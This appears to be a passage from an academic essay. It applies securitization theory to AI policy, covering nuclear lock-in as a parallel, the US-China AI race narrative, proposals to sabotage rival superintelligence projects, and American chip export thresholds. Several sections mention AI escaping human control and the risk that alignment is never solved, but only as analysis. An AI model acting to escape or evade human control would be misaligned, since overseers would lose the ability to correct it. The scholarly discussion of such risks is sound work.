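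### How nuclear weapons became locked in

Sears's theory explains why an attempt fails at a given moment, but not why the great powers still had nuclear weapons eighty years after the Baruch Plan, long after most people had accepted that a nuclear war could be catastrophic. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on his work and proposes two mechanisms to explain this.

One reason rival great powers fail to act is that people disagree early on about the danger. In 1945 leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of the atomic bomb or even a world government, but others saw the bomb as a bigger version of existing weapons. By the time few people doubted the danger, armies, alliances and industries had grown up around nuclear weapons, making them hard to remove. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest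 to control when people know least about its effects and has become hard to change by the time they know more.

The second mechanism would operate even if everyone agreed about the danger. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. If, for illustration, the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year, a president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4 per cent, which may seem acceptable in exchange for peace. Over a century the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and over two centuries about 87 per cent. Each generation can accept the same risk and will probably avoid such a war, but the chance that deterrence eventually fails keeps rising towards certainty.

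People alive today get most of the benefit and leave much of the expected harm to their descendants and to other countries. The lock-in article suggests that voters don't make this calculation consciously. Surveys during and after the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed to them a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

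Other scholars place more weight on habit. Lewis Jones argues that deterrence, though dangerous, is a routine that gives states ontological security, a stable sense of who they are and how they relate to others, and that they are reluctant to give up this security. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also point to ideas about time. Officials who heed a warning of extinction must accept that human history could end, but they tend to treat the threat as a permanent feature of the world instead. These explanations are compatible with the generational bargain, though they are harder to test.

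Some restraint was possible despite lock-in. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that after the Baruch Plan failed, governments eventually agreed on test bans and on rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) recounts that they also kept the weapons out of Antarctica, orbit and the seabed, and that the superpowers negotiated limits on their missiles. These measures made a nuclear world less dangerous, but the great powers kept their arsenals.

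The lock-in article suggests that the same logic could apply to AI. There has certainly been similar disagreement about the danger, and companies and armed forces are already building AI into their work. The generational bargain is a weaker parallel, because nuclear deterrence is dangerous for as long as it lasts, whereas many researchers think humanity must survive the transition to superintelligence only once, after which a well-designed system would be safe. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung doubt that anyone can solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims once and for all. If they are right, each new generation of models could carry a small risk that looks acceptable to whoever releases it, and the total risk would grow with each release, as it does with each year of nuclear deterrence.

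### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted governments to adopt "existential security", a policy centred on humankind's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that such a policy could be carried out by "a global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states. They also object that Sears blurs riskification and securitization, which Corry had distinguished. A threat justifies emergency measures until it is defeated, but if a distant risk to humanity also justifies them, they could continue indefinitely.

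Hobson and Corry's clearest example of where this could lead is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilization. Bostrom considered global surveillance and preventive policing as possible answers. Hobson and Corry also object to speaking of humanity as a single group, since governments have used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude some people and justify violence against them. Whoever decides what counts as a danger to everyone will have a nationality and interests.

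The Baruch Plan makes this objection stronger than Hobson and Corry claim. From Moscow's perspective, the United States was asking for a world authority in which its friends would have a majority. The authority would be able to inspect Soviet territory and punish violations without a veto, while the United States kept the only atomic bombs. Even if American officials sincerely believed that the plan would save humanity, it would have left the United States in a commanding position for years. Vuori describes macrosecuritization by a state as a bid for a leading position among the powers, often in language that hides whose interest it serves.

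Sears accepted part of the criticism, writing in a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in order to create a single humanity. But the criticism concerns who would hold power, and everyone still shares the danger. A Soviet citizen in 1946 could reasonably have feared both American domination and nuclear war. An arrangement made in humanity's name should therefore bind its sponsor no later than it binds everyone else, which the Baruch Plan did not do.

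Campaigners can also avoid speaking for humanity. According to Vuori, the groups behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons seem to have achieved more by describing what the weapons do to people than earlier activists had by warning of the end of civilization. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

### A demanding definition and ten cases

Sears defines failure so broadly that the definition itself makes a finding of failure likely. He says a macrosecuritization fails when states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked only whether an audience accepted the claim of a threat. Sears also asks whether the response worked. A researcher who uses his definition must therefore judge how great the danger is and what would remove it, although securitization theory was meant to leave those judgements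 to others.

The phrase "reduce or neutralize" also covers very different results. The rules against nuclear proliferation reduced a danger without ending it, and Sears treats them as at least a partial success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov write that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. They disagree mostly about how much reduction counts as success, but a different threshold would change how many of the ten cases support the theory.

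Sears's explanation also risks being circular. He attributes success to agreement among the great powers that a danger to humanity demands extraordinary action, but such agreement is very close to what a successful macrosecuritization is. The three variables explain more, because a researcher can in principle observe a shift in power or a leader's beliefs before knowing the outcome.

Ten cases are few for that purpose, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons, and two others, global warming and the climate emergency, are stages of one problem. Even if each of the three variables could take only two values, there would be eight combinations, but Sears studied only three cases in detail. All three variables favoured failure in 1946 and success around 1970, so neither case shows which variable matters most.

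The case of nuclear winter is more informative. In 1983, one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, American scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet. The superpowers were deeply hostile and both had large military establishments with a stake in the weapons, yet Sears lists the warning among the successes. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow two years later, said afterwards that the research had been a great stimulus to act. The case suggests a leader who believes in the common danger can sometimes outweigh the other two conditions, although Gorbachev also had an economy that could no longer afford the arms race.

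## How the race with China became the security problem

Many American officials still believed in very powerful AI when they shifted their attention from the technology itself to China. Like many company heads, they accepted the forecast that AGI might be close, which had alarmed scientists in 2023, and concluded that the United States had to build it first.

### From a Chinese plan to a race for AGI

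In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used it to argue against restrictions on their work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race narrative, gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg. When senators questioned him in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

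The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had already discussed China at length in an earlier report, made the worry official. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 the commissioners warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and commercial developers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. On their argument, falling behind in ordinary military and economic uses of AI would be bad enough, even without superintelligence.

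AGI became part of the argument after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, policy circles in Washington took up the ideas that AGI would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. If all three are true, a country that falls a few months behind may never catch up.

People worried about threats to humanity helped bring these ideas into government. Jason Matheny, who worked at the commission and later in Biden's White House, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research centres that influenced the administration. The foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, so the publication had no obvious motive to exaggerate the foundation's role.

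Republicans and Democrats both adopted the language of a race. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats, and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls this outlook "AI nationalism". At those hearings, industry witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values, and several senators then took up the idea.

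### Four questions for "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the fullest version of the argument in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to act like billions of automated scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed country, because better sensors could find its submarines and robot factories could mass-produce missile defences.

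He thought China was behind but could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing methods or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories.

*Who speaks?* Aschenbrenner held no public office. His authority came from having worked at OpenAI and from his claim that only a few hundred people understood what was coming. He also started an investment fund based on his forecast, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial interest in persuading others, but it is not evidence of bad faith, because somebody who sincerely believed the forecast would make the same investments.

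In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner described what was to be protected as the nation, and elsewhere as the free world. He wrote in the chapter on China that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique, appeared six weeks later on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly concerned a danger from AGI to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China.

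The counts are fair but crude, because a writer can describe a danger to everyone without using either word. Aschenbrenner compared AI to an alien species that people could not yet fully control, and thought developers might have to stop for six months at a critical moment. His order of priorities is better evidence than the counts. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter, he reduced his position to three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He called the risks in the last principle "manageable", but wrote that liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first.

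Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down against spies, the largest computing clusters built in the United States, and companies made to work with the intelligence services and the armed forces. He expected this to lead to a government-run programme that he called "the Project". Secrecy and state direction of private research are exceptional measures that go well beyond normal politics, so he made a complete securitizing move, unlike the signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction.

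Officials accepted his description of the contest more readily than his remedy. American politicians in both parties now speak of a race, though many did so before he wrote. As late as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found that secrecy and controls on AI had not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. It also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a struggle for survival.

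### A Manhattan Project and a Chinese model

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed an official version of the Project, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Unlike Aschenbrenner, the commission had formal standing and was addressing a legislature that could pay for the program, but its recommendation gave nobody new powers.

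The comparison with the atomic bomb had already been applied to China. According to a report in *The New Yorker* cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as the best American systems. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, said the model showed how close the race was and that Trump had been right to remove rules that China might not copy. On 21 January Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which had a $249 million contract with the Pentagon, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell Trump that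 "America Must Win the AI War".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew a different lesson from DeepSeek and argued for stricter controls on chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Companies could therefore use the same race to justify policies as different as fewer rules for themselves, more rules for their customers, and a larger defence budget.

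### Protecting the lead

The administration made the race official in July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a statement published with the plan, Trump called it "a national security imperative" to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025)).

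By this time, officials still spoke of a race with China but no longer agreed on what winning it meant. Biden's officials had feared that China would reach AGI first, but Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. A contest for market share may also have no end, which makes it hard to say when a country could safely relax.

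Most of the plan's measures are ordinary. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations, on subjects such as building permits, training grants and government purchasing. By 27 August 2026 the government had completed seven and partly carried out 54, and the researchers could not verify progress on 33. An administration that feared for the nation's survival would probably have moved faster. The plan combines the language of national securitization with industrial policy.

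The language of a race still affected decisions. In May 2026, Trump postponed the order on voluntary review of new models. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, he explained that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Sacks had told Trump the review could turn into a licensing system and slow releases.

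In June, Trump signed a version of the order after all. That month he also replaced Biden's main directive on AI and national security with one meant to speed up military use and keep what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls "technological overmatch against every adversary". In September, when reporters asked about calls to slow AI development, he again pointed to the American lead and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

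### How a race crowds out restraint

In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful even before any race existed, by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and making conflict between states more likely. Later writers, drawing partly on Sears's work on rival powers, have described how this might happen.

If a country's survival depends on winning the AI race, any delay helps its enemy, including delay caused by safety rules. Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill on testing the largest models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws ran advertisements with the same message in 2025. This argument only requires that rules take time, so neither campaign had to show that the rules were bad at reducing risk.

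When the race with China is treated as the security problem, people who recommend caution can be ignored or come under suspicion. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Bessent thus applied the word "safety", which others had used when discussing the danger to humanity, to the threat from a rival.

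The effect can also cross borders. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line put people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails in a very difficult position. Any official in Beijing who wants to go faster can cite the American plan in support.

The evidence that cautious experts have lost access is weaker for AI than for the atomic bomb. Sanders attracted insults, but he held his event on Capitol Hill, and the heads of the laboratories that warn about AI still advise governments. By then, Bessent himself was in line to lead talks on AI with China. Race rhetoric made restraint politically harder, but not impossible.

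### Can there be a race with one runner?

A government can keep racing after its opponent has dropped out. *Against Aschenbrenner* cites the Manhattan Project, which the United States continued after the German bomb programme had failed. In the late 1950s, American politicians also demanded more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which had far fewer missiles than they thought.

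In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, traces the broader talk of a new cold war largely to the securitization of AI by officials and commentators who see it as the key to national security.

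Chinese policy gives this view some support. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread the technology through the economy and does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards AGI. The state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a crash programme to build AGI would require.

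Whether the race with China is real depends on what "race" means. Chinese and American companies certainly compete. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* puts the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said that they want to build AGI. There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, but this does not rule out a secret programme.

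The most speculative claim is that the winner would gain lasting dominance. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal, and other researchers expect espionage to erase any lead. AI Frontiers also considers it unlikely that one side would suddenly pull far ahead. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic makes that last judgement less certain.

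Much of the criticism also overlooks that Aschenbrenner's claim was conditional. He wrote that China would make an extraordinary effort "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of AGI. Proof that they had not yet done so in 2025 would not refute him, but it would leave open the possibility that American speeches about a race for dominance will persuade them.

### The case for winning

Supporters of a race can accept that AI could escape human control, and Aschenbrenner made that danger part of his case for a lead. He argued that a country two months ahead of a determined rival has no time for caution, while a country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by spending six months on safety and still be first.

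He also argued against relying on a treaty. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead on superintelligence is enough to win, a government could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and each side would fear that the other was about to cheat. Leaders who take AI seriously enough to want a treaty would also understand what they could gain by breaking it. He therefore wanted the United States to wait until it had clearly won before offering China a deal, in which it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

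Companies have made milder versions of this case. Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Anthropic argues that a large American lead by 2028 would also help engage Chinese experts on AI safety, presumably because a country comfortably ahead has less to fear from talking.

There is also a practical argument for involving national security officials. Only intelligence services can protect a laboratory from other intelligence services, and a stolen model would be dangerous in the hands of a careless government as well as a hostile one. These officials also have money, secret information about foreign programmes, and powers over companies. The scientists who appealed on behalf of humanity in 2023 got a great deal of attention but almost no binding measures. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may reasonably prefer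 to work through existing security institutions, despite their flaws, rather than wait for a better institution to be created.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a race could end in defeat, war, or the loss of human control, and that the plan to win safely depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to stand by while the United States gained the power to disarm it, and then accept American terms. Washington would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they doubt that an administration whose declared aim is dominance would want this.

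The last assumption is the weakest. *Against Aschenbrenner* points out that officials must believe the nation's survival depends on staying ahead in order to build a long lead, then stop believing it at the decisive moment in order to use that lead up. Trump's behaviour in May 2026 suggests how hard that would be. He was confident that the United States led everybody, and he treated the lead as a reason to avoid even a voluntary review. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's plan, though one decision about a modest order cannot show what a president would do in an emergency.

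A person can also accept that the US is in a race with China without believing that safety rules would make it lose. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that it matters very much who builds superintelligence, but argues that the effect of safety regulation on the US lead is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, a China hawk has no reason to oppose the testing and reporting rules that legislators have proposed so far. The argument does not extend to a long pause, which would delay development by design.

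### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should deter one another from pursuing superintelligence. The three came from different sides of the debate. Hendrycks directs the center that published the statement on extinction, Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned about China, and Wang had paid for the advertisement about an AI war. They called their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres.

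The proposal mixes the two kinds of securitization. Each government would act to protect itself from a rival, which is national securitization, and attacking another country's computers in peacetime is an extraordinary measure. Yet the proposal is meant to keep anyone from rushing to superintelligence, which is what those who speak for humanity want. The three men also warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse, as people once said "Better dead than Red".

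An arrangement like this needs no trust, which is its main attraction where treaties have failed. But deterrence works only if the threat is believable. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looked harmless. They add that either might take the risk if it saw the other's systems rapidly improving themselves, just as American leaders risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962.

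Aschenbrenner had noticed the same incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters and considered it one of the period's dangers, because each side would want to strike before the other pulled irreversibly ahead. The threat could calm governments or panic them, depending on how well they can see what their rivals are doing. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but a laboratory's progress is mostly invisible from outside. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar estimate without the company's permission before deciding whether to attack.

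## Security made through export controls, directives and secrecy

American officials have acted on the AI race with China mostly through licences, contracts and classification. They decide which chips may leave the country, which companies may supply the armed forces, and who may read findings about an AI model. They rarely accompany these decisions with speeches about national survival, so a scholar who studied only speeches would miss most of them.

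### What the Paris School looks for

The French political scientist Didier Bigo argued in *Security and Immigration* (2002) that Europe's police forces, border guards and intelligence services helped turn migration into a security problem in the 1990s, largely through their ordinary work. He described these officials as managers of unease. They hold the databases and the expertise, compete with one another for budgets and missions, and tend to see threats in whatever their tools can detect.

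Jef Huysmans's *What's in an Act?* (2011) describes "little security nothings", such as writing a piece of software or adding a name to a list. None of these steps is a decision to suspend the rules, and it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thierry Balzacq argued that a security tool can itself imply who or what is a threat. For example, if police may search a fingerprint database of asylum seekers, every applicant becomes a possible suspect, whatever ministers say about refugees.

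This approach calls for different evidence. Researchers studying a speech to parliament can ask who makes the security claim and who accepts it. For a licensing rule, it is more useful to ask which office wrote it, how it classifies people or goods, what answer applicants get by default, and which ordinary protections, such as advance notice, no longer apply.

Counting every official list as securitization would make the term meaningless, since officials also keep lists of restaurants and fishing boats. A reasonable limit is to count a routine only when officials justify it on security grounds and it removes protections that people or firms would otherwise have. Export controls on AI chips meet both conditions.

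### The first chip controls and the diffusion rule

Before 2018 the United States let its firms sell China a range of semiconductor products and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales of the advanced chips used to train AI models and of items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the restrictions by citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", in which civilian technology also serves the armed forces.

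Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This earlier speech counts against the strongest version of the Paris School's claim. But Sullivan did not say which chips he meant, and officials and engineers worked out the figures that determined whether a company could sell a given product.

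The Bureau of Industry and Security revised those figures a year later. Nvidia, the main supplier, had kept selling to China by slowing the connections between its chips, so officials dropped connection speed as a test and relied on processing power. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also answers 43 public comments, showing how officials argue for security outside speeches. When a commenter asked for more time before such rules took effect, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. Officials were defending an effective date by appealing to urgency, which is part of what the Copenhagen School calls the grammar of security.

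The bureau also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. By that standard, a rival harms American national security by catching up, even if it never uses the technology against anyone.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some models' weights for the first time. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials could stop enforcing a worldwide security measure without having to argue that the danger had passed. The bureau did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, and according to the law firm Morrison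 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it had been unclear in the meantime which parts were still valid.

### How a chip falls on one side of the line

The 2023 rule depends on a figure called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip usually does about half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long, so the product stays roughly the same. If the product differs between lengths, the highest value counts.

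Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The H20 is a weaker version that Nvidia designed for China.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 3.3 times the threshold |
| H20 | 296 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 49 per cent of the threshold |

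Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the figure in the table, because it assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in its calculations. The rule does not count that shortcut. For the H20, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* gives 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying the two also produces 2,368.

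Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default for exports to China. Chips with lower scores could also need one if they packed a lot of processing into a small area. One of these lower limits started at 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Another started at 1,600 but applied only to chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's density is 2.9, which is its score divided by its silicon area of about 814 square millimetres. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without a licence, but not the H100.

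*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that the H100 exceeds the threshold "by almost 10x". That is correct for the lower limit of 1,600 but not for 4,800.

The threshold contains an image of a threat in Balzacq's sense, because it measures what matters most for training a new model or running a large simulation. Running a finished model usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, so an official who feared large numbers of Chinese AI agents more than a Chinese training run would have set a different threshold. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that one of the new China-specific chips was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

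### When the president picks the chip

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 chip now also needed an export licence, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The chip's score had not changed. The public learned of the letter from Nvidia's filing to investors. By July the administration had said it would grant the licences. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, apparently to help domestic suppliers, according to IFP.

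On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory and the same processing performance score of 15,832. The Bureau of Industry and Security then had to change its rules to allow the sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

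AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names as an example beside the H200, scores about 20,900. The B30A, a newer Nvidia chip that Trump had declined to sell to China a month earlier, would score between 27,000 and 30,000 on IFP's figures. Officials set the 2026 limit above a chip the president had already chosen, whereas in 2023 they set the limit first and Nvidia designed a chip to fit under it.

The January rule limits an exporter's sales of a product to China to half of its sales of that product in the United States, and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government also takes 25 per cent of the revenue through a tariff. Such a payment does not prevent a chip from being used to design a weapon, so this part of the policy looks more like a trade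 bargain than a defence against a mortal threat.

Sales may not have followed. BeInCrypto's *U.S. AI Chip Export Clampdown Likely to Pressure Nvidia and AMD Shares* reported that Nvidia disclosed no shipments of data-centre chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in April 2026.

### Renting a chip without importing it

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on one in Malaysia over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that providing computing power remotely was not an export. Chinese-owned companies abroad were another gap in the controls. Quartz (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 officials issued guidance that a chip needs a licence if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China, wherever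 the buyer is.

On 16 November, days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the bureau released a rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. By comparison, xAI's Colossus site had 150,000 H100s in mid-2025. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

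The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on from there. American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes does not include the January policy on the H200, so as of early December 2026, direct sales to China of chips scoring 4,800 or more need a licence, with case-by-case review below 21,000 and a presumption of refusal above it.

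This episode fits Bigo's picture of officials competing over a threat well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department administers export controls. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, described a split within the administration over chip sales and a clash earlier that month between the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A controversy over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials had been investigating since 2024, had added to the pressure.

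The bureau also used an unusual procedure, an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites a description of this procedure as one that agencies often reserve for emergencies. For export controls, however, the 2018 law allows officials to skip advance consultation at any time. They also skipped it in January 2026, when they were loosening the rules and had little basis for claiming an emergency. An exceptional power has thus become routine, as Huysmans would expect.

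### What the controls achieve and what outsiders can check

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is one of the few inputs to AI that a government can count and withhold. IFP, which favours strict limits, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to less than seven times. A numerical threshold also treats similar products alike and lets a company calculate in advance whether it needs permission.

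Outsiders can read the formula but see much less of how officials apply it. One commenter on the 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to include pending applications, refusals and conditional approvals in any licensing data it published. The bureau replied that the law generally requires it to withhold such information unless release is in the national interest. The restriction protects companies' trade secrets, but it also stops researchers from checking whether approvals match the announced policy. This matters more now that applications are reviewed case by case, because researchers can no longer infer the usual outcome from the published rule.

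Chip controls are a more successful securitization than the 2023 warnings about extinction, if success is judged by Vuori's test of who gained new rights. The US government can now forbid sales that were lawful in 2021. But officials are protecting the country's lead over China, and the controls do not limit the models that American companies build with the same chips.

### What Biden ordered in October 2024

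Export rules keep AI hardware away from rivals. On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on the American government's own use of AI. It set deadlines for dozens of tasks, most of them administrative.

Biden told the intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI developers as a priority and to warn companies about it. Defence and intelligence agencies were to buy AI faster and share computing resources. The AI Safety Institute became the main point of contact for companies and was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The Energy Department and the National Security Agency were to run classified tests for nuclear and cyber risks.

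A companion framework listed forbidden uses. Agencies could not use AI to target people for exercising their constitutional rights, or remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and keep an inventory, though officials could grant waivers. The framework was public, but the memorandum also had a classified annex.

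In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with a new directive, and Biden's deadlines lost their force as presidential orders. Two elements of the memorandum also have other authority behind them. The renamed institute still tests models for cyber and biological risks, as the commerce secretary directed in 2025. In the defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

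Officials can issue a memorandum quickly and include details that no public law could contain. But its safeguards are as easy to replace as its instructions to go faster, and unless someone leaks or publishes inventories, nobody outside government can tell how often agencies used the waivers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

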